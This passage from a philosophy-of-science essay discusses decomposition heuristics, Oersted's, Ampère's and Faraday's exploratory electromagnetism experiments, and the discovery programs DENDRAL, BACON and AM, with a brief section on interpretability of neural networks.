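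Decomposition works best on what the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, in which parts within a group affect one another much more strongly than parts in different groups do. His example was a building with well-insulated walls between its rooms. Suppose a temperature difference between two corners of one room halves every five minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every ten hours. After an hour, the first difference has shrunk to less than a thousandth of its original size, but the second has shrunk by only 7 percent. During that hour, someone can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) explains that Simon expected such systems to be common because complex things often form from the bottom up, with the strongest interactions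 first, as when particles form atoms and atoms form molecules.

Siekevitz's experiment worked because the fractions of the liver were nearly independent in this sense. He could separate them and recover the original activity by mixing two of them. Pressing yeast disturbed fermentation much more, and the slow reactions in the juice misled researchers about what happens in a living cell. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero (2013) argue that some explanations in neuroscience use neither localization nor decomposition. If they are right, a researcher who looks only for separate parts with separate tasks will not think of such explanations.

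### Could have been used

Darden says only that her strategies "could have been used", not that the biologists followed them. She calls the strategies compiled hindsight, meaning advice extracted from past cases. Fry's history supports this caution. According to him, Hoagland and Zamecnik had no guiding theory. They built a system they could take apart and identified its components one by one. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a biochemist can know that forming a bond takes energy without having a theory of how cells make proteins. But that knowledge would have led Hoagland and Zamecnik to activated amino acids at most. They found transfer RNA by experiment, and Darden says that reasoning backward from the protein did not suggest it.

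Crick's adaptor is much better evidence that such reasoning can identify an unknown component. He considered what the bases can and cannot do, and inferred that adaptors exist and how they recognize the template. He was largely right. Yet Fry found no record that anyone had tried to test the idea, and he regards its success as a rare exception. He thinks predictions about complex biological systems usually fail because theorists do not know about all the components. Gamow's cavities, the reversed digestive enzymes and the ribosomal template all failed for this reason.

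These failures matter for judging the strategies because advice drawn from successful cases may look better than it is, as may Peirce's stories of successful guesses. Darden does not count how often the same kinds of reasoning led to false hypotheses. The strategies could still be worth using if most of the hypotheses they suggest are false, provided that testing takes little time and money.

Darden also compares the scientist to an engineer, who fills gaps in a design by reasoning from the parts on either side. The comparison is helpful, but an engineer can stop at any design that works, while a scientist has to find the one the cell uses. Crick's three-base adaptor, for example, was a reasonable design, but people who followed it looked for fragments that did not exist.

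Philosophers have recently asked whether these heuristics suit artificial neural networks, which programmers train rather than assemble from parts with known tasks. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, see a serious obstacle in superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that one neuron helps to represent several unrelated things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are more hopeful. They recommend Darden and Craver's strategies to researchers and deny that a network must have one true decomposition, since different divisions may be useful for different purposes. Marcin Rabiza defends decomposition and localization for such networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), but warns in *Topological explanations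 of deep neural networks* (2026) that large networks often behave as if they cannot be decomposed, and proposes explaining some of their behavior by their overall structure. In one of Rabiza's examples, a network has to separate points in the middle of a line from points at both ends. A network with a single hidden unit fails whatever its settings, because the unit's output can only rise or only fall along the line, so no cutoff separates the middle from both ends. This explains the failure without assigning tasks to parts, but an example with such a tiny network does not show that large networks resist decomposition. Superposition rules out matching each feature to its own neuron, but researchers could still use Darden's strategies if they found patterns of activity across many neurons that behave almost independently.

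## Electromagnetism in 1820 and 1821: hypotheses from experiment

In the summer of 1820, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Oersted reported that a wire carrying an electric current turns a nearby compass needle. Physicists could easily reproduce the effect but could hardly describe it, whereas the biologists who studied protein synthesis at least knew what kind of thing they were looking for. Within fifteen months, André-Marie Ampère in Paris and Michael Faraday in London had each developed new concepts for such effects, largely by moving wires and magnets around to see what happened.

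### Oersted's needle

Others had looked for a link between electricity and magnetism before Oersted. Humphry Davy, in *On the Magnetic Phenomena Produced by Electricity*, recalls one of several false leads, Johann Ritter's claim that a needle made of silver and zinc lines itself up with the earth's magnetism. Skulls in the Stars' *The birth of electromagnetism (1820)* (2011) reprints Oersted's own account, written ten years later. While preparing a lecture for April 1820, he conjectured that a current's magnetic effect must act sideways, since people had so often looked for one along the current and found nothing.

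At the lecture, Oersted ran a current through a thin platinum wire above a compass. The needle moved, but the effect was feeble, seemed irregular and made little impression on the audience, according to his account quoted in *HC Oersted og opdagelsen af elektromagnetismen*. He returned to it about three months later with a stronger battery and published his results on July 21. IEEE Milestones quotes him as saying that well-known physicists had missed the effect because they had left the circuit open.

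The wire also has to run along the needle, because a weak current in a wire laid across the needle does not turn it. The circuit can be open or closed and the wire can lie along or across the needle, but the needle turns in only one of these four combinations. Someone who began with an open circuit and the wire across the needle could close the circuit, open it again, and then turn the wire to lie along the needle, without ever seeing the needle move.

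Physicists were used to describing forces as attractions and repulsions, but the magnetic needle turned to lie across the wire instead of moving toward or away from it. Friedrich Steinle, in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), says that experimenters often took half a page to describe an arrangement of one battery, one wire and one needle, giving compass points for everything, and still could not state a general rule. According to Blondel and Benseghir (2017), people did not at first interpret the result as a magnetic effect of electric currents.

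### Ampère's first weeks

François Arago brought the news to the Paris Academy of Sciences on September 4. Ampère, a member of its mathematics section, presented his first results on September 18 and 25. He wrote them up in October in his *Memoir Presented to the Royal Academy of Sciences*, which appeared in English translation in 2025.

Ampère began by distinguishing two states of a battery. When nothing connects its ends, the battery has what he called electric tension, and it attracts light objects. When a conductor connects them, the tension nearly disappears and a current flows. Ampère laid a compass needle on the battery itself and found that it turned when he connected the ends and swung back when he broke the connection. Adding nitric acid to water in the circuit made the water conduct better, which could only lower the tension, yet the needle turned further. The effect on the needle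 therefore depended on the current rather than the tension.

He then found a rule that replaced the half-page descriptions. If you imagine yourself lying in the current, facing the needle, with the current flowing from your feet to your head, the needle's north-pointing end moves to your left. If the current flows north through a wire above the needle, you are face down with your head to the north, so that end moves west. If the wire is below the needle, you are on your back, and it moves east. The rule also worked for a needle lying on the battery, provided the current flows through the battery from the negative end to the positive and returns through the wire. This let Ampère treat the battery and the wire as parts of one continuous circuit.

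Next Ampère hung a straight wire so that it could swing toward or away from a fixed wire parallel to it. The wires attracted each other when their currents flowed in the same direction and repelled each other when they flowed in opposite directions. Whewell quotes Ampère's remark that nobody could have deduced this from Oersted's result, since two pieces of soft iron each affect a magnet but do not affect each other. The effect also differed from ordinary electrical attraction, in which opposites attract and objects separate after touching, whereas Ampère's wires stayed together.

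He proposed that magnets contain currents circulating around their axes, so that the forces between two magnets, or between a magnet and a wire, are really forces between currents. As Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, recounts, he eventually gave the force between two short pieces of current as

i i′ ds ds′ (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β) / r².

Here i and i′ are the strengths of the currents, ds and ds′ are the lengths of the pieces, and r is the distance between them. The angles α and β are measured between each piece and the line joining them, and γ is the angle between the two planes that each contain that line and one of the pieces. For pieces lying side by side with their currents in the same direction, α and β are 90 degrees and γ is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and the pieces attract. For pieces one behind the other on the same line, the bracket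 equals −½ and they repel.

Ampère's early experiments may not have been aimed at this formula. Steinle, who found working papers unknown to earlier historians, argues that Ampère had no clear research program until the end of the first three weeks, and that his later descriptions of his own work hide this. Hofmann accepts that exploratory experiments contributed to Ampère's success, along with his metaphysical views and his position outside the dominant school of French physics.

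### Faraday's eight positions

Faraday was a chemical assistant at the Royal Institution when he began to study electromagnetism seriously in 1821. In *On some new Electro-Magnetical Motions, and on the Theory of Magnetism*, he writes that he wanted to find out where a needle stands in relation to a current-carrying wire. He set the wire upright, brought a pivoted needle up to it, and noted where the wire seemed to attract or repel the needle. He expected four such positions, one attractive and one repulsive for each pole, but found eight, four for each pole.

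| Place of the wire along the needle | On one side of the needle | On the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Between the pivot and a point near the tip | Attraction | Repulsion |
| Between that point and the tip | Repulsion | Attraction |

Faraday concluded that the true pole lies a little way inside the tip, and that it tends to travel around the wire. A short calculation shows why the reversal supports this. Measure distances along the needle from its pivot, and let the pole be at p and the wire at w, a small distance h to one side. The wire is then at a distance r = √((p − w)² + h²) from the pole. If the force F on the pole acts at right angles to the line between pole and wire, the part of it that moves the needle toward the wire is

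F (p − w) / r.

This is positive while the wire is closer to the pivot than the pole is, zero when the wire is directly opposite the pole, and negative beyond that. Faraday saw this sequence, including the position where the wire did not move the needle. If the wire had simply attracted the pole, the corresponding quantity would be Fh/r, which never changes sign.

A pole that always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the wire should keep going around the wire. To show this, Faraday first mounted a crank-shaped wire between two small cups of mercury, so that it could turn while carrying current. When he held a magnetic pole at the center, the wire swung around until it hit the magnet. He then stood a magnet upright in a basin of mercury, with one pole just above the surface, and hung a straight wire beside it with its lower end in the mercury. The wire circled the pole for as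 long as the current flowed. He also weighted a magnet with platinum so that it floated upright, and made its pole circle a fixed wire. The published edition of *Faraday to Charles-Gaspard De La Rive 12 September 1821* dates the discovery of these rotations to September 3 and 4.

In that letter Faraday called the usual attractions and repulsions between needle and wire "deceptions". He treated the circular motion as the simple case and explained the others by combining circles. For example, a pole equidistant from two parallel wires with opposite currents moves in a straight line through the gap between them, as if the wires first attracted and then repelled it. Each wire pushes the pole around itself, one clockwise and the other counterclockwise, and the two pushes combine into a straight path.

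### Exploring and testing

Steinle (1997), in *Entering New Fields*, introduced the term "exploratory experimentation" for work of this kind. No specific theory drives it, and researchers typically do it when they lack a theory or even suitable concepts. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, finds four features in Steinle's account. Experimenters systematically vary many conditions and look for stable regularities, often of the form "if this, then that". They revise their concepts when they cannot express those regularities with the existing ones, and they look for the simplest arrangement that shows the effect, as Faraday did with his basin of mercury.

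Nobody had a theory that required eight needle positions, whereas Arago was looking for a bright spot that Fresnel's theory of light predicted, and failing to find it would have counted against the theory.

The same person may do both kinds of work within days. Once Faraday believed that poles circle wires, he could predict what would happen inside a coil of wire. The end of the coil that attracts a pole from outside should repel the same pole once it is inside, because the circular path leads in at one end, out at the other and back around the outside. He wound a coil around a glass tube and floated a magnetized needle in water beside it. The needle went in past the end that attracted it and along the tube to the far end. This experiment tested a stated hypothesis, and Faraday could not have designed it before his exploration gave him the idea of circular motion.

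### What handling the wire added

Besides selective and creative abduction, Magnani describes manipulative abduction, in which handling things produces information that thought alone had not supplied. Faraday's needle is a good example. He did not set out to locate the pole, but he learned where it was by drawing the needle slowly past the wire.

The historian David Gooding reconstructed Faraday's experiments from his notebooks and by repeating some of them. He argued that Faraday's sketches and hand movements helped him form the idea of rotation, rather than just recording an idea he already had. Gooding used the word "construals" for provisional ways of making sense of a result. Steinle pursues similar goals but thinks Gooding's account is vague about how the new concepts formed, because it leaves out Faraday's prominent aim of reducing everything to a simple case. This criticism seems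 fair, because handling a needle produces a long list of positions but doesn't explain why Faraday reduced the list to a circle.

The idea of something circling the wire was also not new, since Faraday credits William Wollaston with suggesting that an electromagnetic current passes around the wire's axis. Faraday learned from the apparatus that each pole acts on the wire separately and that the wire pushes the pole in a circle. Someone might have deduced this from Wollaston's suggestion, but Faraday's paper mentions nobody who had. Faraday found the surprising reversal near the tip by manipulating the apparatus, but he himself had to supply the hypothesis that the pole circles the wire. His step from the reversal to this hypothesis still has the form of Peirce's schema, since the reversal would be a matter of course if the pole moved that way.

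### Whether exploration is free of theory

An experimenter cannot vary everything, and Faraday changed the position of the wire, the pole and the direction of the current because he already believed that these mattered. He also had to know that his apparatus, a single pair of plates, gave motions opposite to those from a battery of several pairs. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, compare exploration without prior assumptions to sending explorers to the Arctic with no plan or reliable equipment. They object to how "exploratory" is used in recent debates about research methods, where it covers almost any analysis of existing data without a hypothesis stated in advance. They think exploration should be systematic, and that researchers should state the assumptions behind it so that others can criticize them.

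None of these experiments was "free of theory" if that includes background theory, which helps experimenters decide what to vary and how to read their instruments. It is more useful to distinguish background theory from a hypothesis under test, which predicts a particular result. Faraday's search for needle positions relied heavily on background theory but not on a hypothesis under test. He expected four positions, but he had not arranged the experiment to find out whether there were four.

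Oersted's lecture experiment falls between exploration and testing. He had a hypothesis about where a magnetic effect would appear, and the experiment could have failed to show it. But the hypothesis was too vague to yield the law of the needle's motion, which he had to find by further trials. Exploration and testing are better understood as the ends of a range, with an experiment closer to testing the more specific the experimenter's expectations are.

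### Many measurements at once

Elliott reports that Richard Burian found a similar way of working in Jean Brachet's research on nucleic acids, which include DNA and RNA. Brachet and his colleagues disturbed the normal workings of cells and looked for correlations between when and where nucleic acids were present and how the cells later changed. Laura Franklin argues that exploration is becoming more important in biology because new instruments measure many features of a system at once. A DNA microarray, for instance, compares the activity of thousands of genes in a single experiment, so a biologist does not have to guess which gene will respond.

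The drawback is a large number of false leads. If a treatment affects none of 10,000 genes, and the biologist follows up every difference that would arise by chance only 5 percent of the time, about 500 genes will look promising. The biologist can eliminate most of them with new data, but not with the data used to pick them.

Elliott's main example is research on nanoparticles, particles less than about 100 nanometers across. Toxicologists had usually measured a dose by its mass, but researchers found that a smaller mass of nanoparticles could do as much harm or more if its total surface area was larger. For round particles of the same material, total surface area is proportional to mass divided by diameter, so half the mass in particles one fifth as wide has two and a half times the surface area. Varying the particles led researchers to reconsider what "dose" should mean, much as varying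 the wire led Faraday to reconsider "attraction". Elliott argues that this work can be exploratory even though toxicologists know they are looking for harm, because Steinle's physicists sometimes also knew which effect they wanted to produce, but not the rules that governed it.

The working group led by Günter Oberdörster, whose plan Elliott analyzes, listed fifteen characteristics of particles to measure. If each had only two possible values, there would be 32,768 combinations. Varying one characteristic at a time would take only sixteen trials, including the starting point, but it could miss effects that need two changes at once, such as Oersted's. Background theory that is too weak to predict a result can therefore still help researchers choose which combinations to try first.

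### When intervention is worth its cost

Kepler had to work with the positions that Mars happened to take. Faraday could put a wire beside the last fraction of an inch of a needle, where the two accounts of the force give different predictions, and he could keep one pole of a magnet out of the way while he watched the other. Intervention is most likely to suggest a new hypothesis when an informative arrangement rarely occurs on its own, or when an experimenter can separate causes that normally act together. Someone who only watched compass needles would have been unlikely to think that a pole circles a current.

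It also helps if each trial is quick and needs little equipment, since most trials lead nowhere. In a later letter, *Faraday to Charles-Gaspard De La Rive 16 November 1821*, Faraday wrote that a pair of plates a few inches square was enough to drive the rotation apparatus, and he sent off his paper about a week after the discovery. Even so, he reports that he could not magnetize a flat steel plate to imitate a spiral of wire, or detect any change in a wire's weight due to the earth's magnetism. He also failed to make a magnet spin on its own axis and decided that such a motion was improbable, but Ampère achieved it within months. Exploration can therefore mislead by failing to produce a real effect, as well as by suggesting false ones.

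The experiments also did not determine which concepts to adopt. Ampère took attraction and repulsion between pieces of current as basic and derived the rest. Faraday knew that Ampère's wires attracted each other but thought this attraction was a complicated result of circular forces. He also found differences between coils and magnets, and wanted evidence other than magnetic effects before he would accept that magnets contain currents. Steinle traces the later dispute between action at a distance and field theory to these few months of work. Most physicists who knew of Faraday's concepts found them nearly unintelligible until James Clerk Maxwell began to put them into mathematical form in the late 1850s.

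## DENDRAL and BACON: hypotheses by computer search

Faraday found eight needle positions by moving a wire along a needle and noting what happened at each place. Herbert Simon thought people arrive at hypotheses in a similar way, by searching a set of possibilities and using what they find to decide where to look next. If he was right, a computer program could do the same, and anyone could inspect its rules.

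### Search through a problem space

Simon set out this view in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (1973) to answer Popper's claim that there can be no logic of having ideas. He treated discovery as problem solving, and problem solving as search through a problem space. The space consists of states, operators that turn one state into another, and a goal, which is a test for recognizing a solution. In the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river, a state specifies who is on each bank and where the boat is, an operator is a boat trip, and the goal is to get everyone safely across.

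Scientists often look for a short rule that fits the data. Suppose the data are the letters ABMCDMEFMGHM. A procedure that tried every possible rule in a fixed order would eventually find one that fits. A procedure that first looked for letters recurring at equal intervals would find the M in every third place, leaving only ABCDEFGH to explain. It would reach the same rule in far fewer trials, which is a good reason to prefer it whether or not the next letters fit the rule. Simon could therefore say that some ways of searching are better than others without solving the problem of induction.

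This is a logic of discovery in the broad sense, because heuristics don't guarantee success. It counters Popper's claim that no such logic is possible, but not his separate claim that a theory's origin has no bearing on whether we should accept it.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, distinguish strong methods, which rely on detailed knowledge of a subject, from weak methods, which work on almost any subject because they assume so little. The simplest weak method, generate-and-test, uses one process to produce candidates and another to check them. Heuristic search modifies earlier candidates and uses the results to decide what to try next. Means-ends analysis compares a candidate with the goal and picks a change that should reduce the difference. Strong methods are usually better, but nobody has them for unexplored subjects. Simon and colleagues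 find it ironic that revolutionary science therefore looks like the trial and error of novices, while routine science looks like the work of experts.

### How DENDRAL identified molecules

DENDRAL was built for a subject that had strong methods. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started the project at Stanford in 1965, and the chemist Carl Djerassi and Bruce Buchanan soon joined them. Buchanan had trained as a philosopher and wrote a memo called *Logics of Scientific Discovery*, which Simon cites in his 1973 essay.

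Chemists can often work out a molecule's formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element, without knowing how the atoms are connected. To learn the connections, they use a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and records how many it detects at each mass. DENDRAL took the formula and this spectrum and proposed structures in three steps, known as plan, generate and test.

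A molecule with the formula C₅H₁₀O has a mass of 86 (12 for each carbon, 1 for each hydrogen and 16 for the oxygen). Suppose the chemist knows that it is a ketone, which has a carbon atom joined to an oxygen atom (CO), with a carbon group on either side. Ketones tend to break next to the CO, and a break on one side leaves the CO attached to the group on the other. The masses of the two possible fragments containing the CO add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28, because the CO, which has a mass of 28, is counted twice.

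The planner looks for a pair of peaks that satisfies this rule. Peaks at 43 and 71, for example, satisfy it because they add up to 114, which is 86 plus 28. Subtracting the mass of CO from each leaves 15 and 43, the masses of CH₃ and C₃H₇. The planner therefore requires a one-carbon group on one side and a three-carbon group on the other. The generator lists every structure that meets this requirement. There are two, because the three-carbon group can attach by its end or its middle. The tester then predicts the spectrum of each and compares it with the real one.

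| Structure | Peaks from a break beside the CO | Further peak at 58 |
|---|---|---|
| CH₃–CO–CH₂CH₂CH₃ | 43 and 71 | Yes |
| CH₃–CO–CH(CH₃)₂ | 43 and 71 | No |
| CH₃CH₂–CO–CH₂CH₃ | 57 only | No |

The peak at 58 comes from a rearrangement that requires a chain of three carbons. If the real spectrum has that peak, the first structure ranks higher. The generator never produces the third structure because the planner has already excluded it.

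With larger molecules, the generator also has to avoid listing the same structure twice, since the same molecule can be drawn starting from any of its atoms. Lederberg solved this by starting from the center. Not counting hydrogen, every molecule without rings has either one bond with half the atoms on each side or one atom whose branches each contain fewer than half of them. For C₆H₁₄, a central bond has three carbons on each side. A three-carbon group comes in two forms, which gives three different pairs. If there is a central atom instead, the other five carbons form branches of one or two carbons each, and only two arrangements are possible: 2, 2 and 1, or 2, 1, 1 and 1. This gives all five structures, each listed once.

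| Formula | Structures |
|---|---|
| C₆H₁₄ | 5 |
| C₁₀H₂₂ | 75 |
| C₂₀H₄₂ | 366,319 |

Adding a nitrogen atom makes the numbers much larger. Around 1970 the DENDRAL group published results for an amine with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, which has 14,715,813 possible structures. The mass spectrum showed that the molecule breaks to leave a fragment with the nitrogen and three carbons. This cut the list to 1,284,792, four times the 321,198 ways of arranging the other seventeen carbons. The program then used nuclear magnetic resonance data, which can show how many CH₃ groups a molecule has and what they are attached to. Every loose end of a carbon chain is a CH₃ group, so a chain with only one cannot branch. The data left only the correct structure.

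### What an exhaustive list guarantees

DENDRAL's generator listed every structure that its vocabulary could express and its constraints allowed. If the constraints are true and the vocabulary is adequate, the right structure must be on the list. It is not guaranteed to rank first, however, because the ranking depends on how well the tester predicts spectra.

It also does not cover a false constraint. Suppose the sample in the ketone example was really the third structure in the table, and an impurity produced the peaks at 43 and 71. The planner would require a one-carbon group, the generator would list the same two structures as before, and the tester would rank one wrong answer above the other. Examining the two candidates more closely would not reveal the mistake. A chemist is better off when false constraints contradict each other, because the list is then empty, which shows that something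 is wrong.

An inadequate vocabulary has the same effect. The first versions of DENDRAL could describe chains and branches but not rings. Given the formula C₆H₁₂, such a program could list every chain structure but would miss cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons. Similarly, a program that records only which atoms are connected treats a molecule and its mirror image as one structure, although the two can have different effects in the body.

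Even so, the guarantee is valuable because it narrows down where a missing answer could be. In most of science, the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something not on the list is too vague to investigate. If the answer is not on DENDRAL's list, then a constraint is false, the vocabulary cannot express the answer, or the program has a bug. A chemist can read the constraints and drop the doubtful ones one at a time. Peirce could have done something similar on the boat if he had written down his assumption that the thief was a waiter.

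### Meta-DENDRAL and later programs

DENDRAL depended on chemists to supply rules about how molecules break. Its developers therefore wrote Meta-DENDRAL, which searched for such rules in the spectra of molecules with known structures. It began with a very general description of a bond that might break, then added details of the neighboring atoms as long as they improved the fit. It then merged overlapping rules and removed those that made too many false predictions. In 1976 the group published rules that Meta-DENDRAL had found for several families of steroids, including some that chemists had not worked out before.

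Kocabas (1991), in *Computational models of scientific discovery*, counts DENDRAL among the earliest programs that scientists successfully used in research. He adds that, even with Meta-DENDRAL, it only evaluated data and formed hypotheses. Unlike the later robot scientist Adam, it did not choose or carry out experiments.

Identifying an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum is still difficult. Exhaustive generators can now list millions of structures per second, but the number of possible structures grows so quickly with the size of the molecule that this speed is often not enough. Many recent programs instead use neural networks to propose likely structures. DiffMS, which Montgomery Bohde and colleagues presented in 2025, starts from the formula and the spectrum, as DENDRAL did. On MassSpecGym, a large benchmark, its first proposal was exactly right only about 2 percent of the time. Another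 2025 system, which combined the programs MIST and MolForge and used more training data, reached about 30 percent. These systems handle a much wider range of molecules than DENDRAL did, but they do not list every possibility, so the data may still allow a structure that they do not propose.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s, used only weak methods. It searched for laws in tables of numbers and had no information about where the numbers came from. Simon and colleagues describe how BACON.4 found Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun (D) and their orbital periods (P). The table shows four of the six planets they used, with D in units of the earth's distance and P in days.

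| Planet | D | P | D/P (× 1,000) | D²/P (× 1,000) | D³/P² (× 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 87.96 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Mars | 1.525 | 687.58 | 2.218 | 3.382 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.49 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |

In this problem space, a state is the set of columns computed so far, the operators multiply or divide one column by another, and the goal is a column in which every entry is the same. BACON's main heuristic is to divide two quantities if they rise together, and to multiply them if one rises as the other falls. P rises with D, so the program computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

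BACON therefore needed three new columns. There are 48 ways to combine D and P using whole-number powers from −3 to 3, excluding the case where both powers are zero. Only two of these combinations are constant, the law and its inverse, so someone trying them in random order would need about sixteen attempts on average to find one. The heuristic saves effort, but with just two variables the space is small enough to search without it.

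The saving is greater when a law involves more variables, because BACON can treat one law as data for the next. For a gas, it first varied the pressure, p, with the amount of gas and the temperature fixed, and found that pressure times volume, pV, was always 2,496 at a temperature of 300. It then varied the temperature, T, and found that pV/T was always 8.32. Finally, it varied the amount, n, and found the full gas law, pV/nT = 8.32. With the same few heuristics, it also found Ohm's law for electrical circuits, the law of refraction and several laws of chemistry.

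### Whether Kepler worked this way

Simon claimed that BACON helps explain how scientists make discoveries. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he argued that we don't need a separate theory of scientific discovery, because discovery is ordinary problem solving applied to science.

Yulin Qin and Simon tested part of this claim with people in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990). They gave fourteen subjects the distances and periods of the planets, without saying what the numbers were, and asked them to find a law that summarized the data. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Recordings made while they worked showed that they mostly searched among possible formulas, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Simon and Qin concluded that a person of ordinary intelligence, by which they meant enough to succeed at a good university, could rediscover the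 law in conditions rather similar to Kepler's.

That seems to overstate what the experiment shows. The subjects knew that there was a law to find, and they had two clean columns of numbers with no irrelevant data. Kepler had to decide to compare distance and period in the first place. The experiment is good evidence that people can carry out the final step by ordinary search, and some evidence that this step is not easy, since nine of the fourteen subjects did not come close.

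Heeffer objects in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that we learn little from BACON about how Kepler found his third law. Kepler wrote that the law occurred to him on March 8, 1618, that he rejected it after a calculation, and that he came back to it on May 15. By then he had worked on Tycho's observations for seventeen years. The law appears in a book about musical and geometrical harmonies, in which Kepler repeatedly starts with a mathematical proportion and checks whether the planets fit it. Heeffer infers that Kepler found the third law this way too, rather than by extracting it from the data. This is plausible, but Heeffer also admits that nobody knows exactly how Kepler came to the idea, so he goes too far in saying that BACON's method does not fit the discovery at all.

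He is more convincing about the data. The first version of BACON worked with three imaginary planets whose distances were 1, 4 and 9 and whose periods were 1, 8 and 27. These fit Kepler's law perfectly, but they also fit

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10.

A fourth planet at distance 16 would have a period of 64 under Kepler's law and 69 under this formula. With only three planets, BACON arrived at Kepler's law because its operators multiply and divide columns but do not add them. The choice of operators therefore excluded a formula that a fourth observation should have ruled out.

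Heeffer's example from optics is worse for BACON. The law of refraction relates the sines of the angles at which light enters and leaves a surface, and Langley's group gave BACON.4 the sines instead of the angles. For centuries the standard measurements were those of Ptolemy, who recorded how light bends as it passes from air into water. For angles of 10, 20 and 30 degrees in air, he gave 8, 15.5 and 22.5 degrees in water, and each further increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. An angle of i degrees in air always corresponds to exactly

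0.825i − 0.0025i²

degrees in water. Real measurements would not be so regular. Ptolemy, or someone who copied his work, probably adjusted them to follow a familiar pattern from astronomical tables. A program looking for a simple formula in Ptolemy's table would find this one, with a perfect fit, and would have no reason to look for the sine law.

In *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* (1990), Stephen Downes also argues that Simon's claims about the process of discovery lack evidence and ignore its social side. Simon and colleagues had acknowledged that science often involves many people over a long time, but thought each person's share of the work could still consist of ordinary problem solving.

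### New concepts

Kepler's third law can be stated using only the two columns of data that BACON received. But the philosopher Carl Hempel had argued in 1966 that important theories use concepts that appear nowhere in the description of the data. Atoms, for example, do not appear in a table of the weights and volumes of gases. Hempel did not think any mechanical routine could supply such concepts.

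BACON.4 is a partial answer, since it can introduce a property that nobody measured. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with five blocks, A to E. An experimenter connects two blocks with a spring, stretches it, lets go and compares the blocks' accelerations. For a given pair, the ratio of the accelerations is always the same.

| Pair | Ratio | Pair | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.20 | | |
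| A and C | 0.80 | B and C | 0.667 |
| A and D | 1.60 | B and D | 1.33 |
| A and E | 1.80 | B and E | 1.50 |

BACON.4 takes the ratios on the left as values of a new property of blocks B to E, which physicists call mass. Dividing the values for C, D and E by the value for B gives the ratios on the right. For instance, 0.80 divided by 1.20 is 0.667. Giving each block a mass does more than rename the measurements, because the ratios on the right could have been ones that no single number per block would fit. It also shortens the law, since five blocks need five numbers instead of one for every pair.

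AM, a program by Douglas Lenat, invented concepts in mathematics. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and hundreds of rules for modifying concepts and judging how interesting they were. It always worked next on the task its rules rated most promising. In about an hour of computing time, it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication and division, and then prime numbers. It also conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century but have not proved.

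These programs refute the claim that no mechanical routine can introduce a new concept. But AM built its concepts out of earlier ones, and BACON.4 could only attach a new number to something that already had a label in the table. It could not hypothesize that a labeled thing consists of smaller things. Given the right chemical data, it found that the values for oxygen and nitrogen are 16 and 14 times the value for hydrogen. Chemists explain such whole numbers with atoms, but Simon and colleagues say that BACON.4 did not discover the atomic theory. They suggest that to do so it would at least need a way to represent atoms and rearrange them into molecules. In *Machine discovery* (1995), Simon said that search often has to extend to new concepts and new ways of representing a problem, and that researchers had only recently begun to study how this happens.

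### Who chose the variables

Critics also object that people did the hard part before BACON started when they chose what to put in the table. This resembles the complaint that programs for analogy depend on descriptions written by their programmers. Simon and colleagues concede that neither BACON nor AM had found anything unknown to science, and that until such a program does, people may claim that its programmers implicitly gave it the answer. They know of no formal way to settle the matter. They reply that they looked for assumptions designed to produce particular laws and found few, and that one short list of heuristics produced laws in many different fields.

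The reply shows that the heuristics are general, but the objection is about the data. A table of the planets could also have included their brightness, their color and the dates on which astronomers last saw them near the moon. BACON could have handled some of this with a longer search, since twenty columns make 190 pairs to compare instead of the one pair that two columns make. But it needed the distances, which astronomers had worked out by assuming that the planets go around the sun rather than by observing them directly.

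In *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon later described discovery as a search through several spaces, including observations, instruments and representations as well as hypotheses. He also gave a larger role to surprise. When something unexpected happens, a good scientist first works out the conditions in which it occurs and then looks for its mechanism. Simon pointed out that only someone with expectations can be surprised, and expectations require knowledge. This account fits the work of Faraday and Kepler better than BACON does, but it depends on the detailed knowledge that BACON was supposed to do without.

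### Would success without a method be a miracle?

The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen argued in 2016 that science must already have a logic of discovery, even if nobody has written it down. He means a computable procedure that starts from known facts and theories and is likely to produce hypotheses that fit a good deal of new data. He thinks machine-learning programs already do this when someone supplies the variables. His main argument concerns Hempel's harder case, in which the hypothesis needs new variables.

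His example is the physicist Wolfgang Pauli. In some radioactive decays an atomic nucleus emits an electron, and physicists found that the electron's energy varied when it should have been fixed. Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries off the rest. He could instead have suggested two particles, a new kind of field, or any of infinitely many other things. Jantzen argues that successful hypotheses make up a vanishingly small share of these possibilities. Suppose a hypothesis has to predict a quantity to within some margin, and the quantity could have any value at all. The acceptable range is a finite part of an infinite line, so if equal ranges of values count equally, its share is zero. Scientists often succeed, which they would never do if they chose hypotheses at random.

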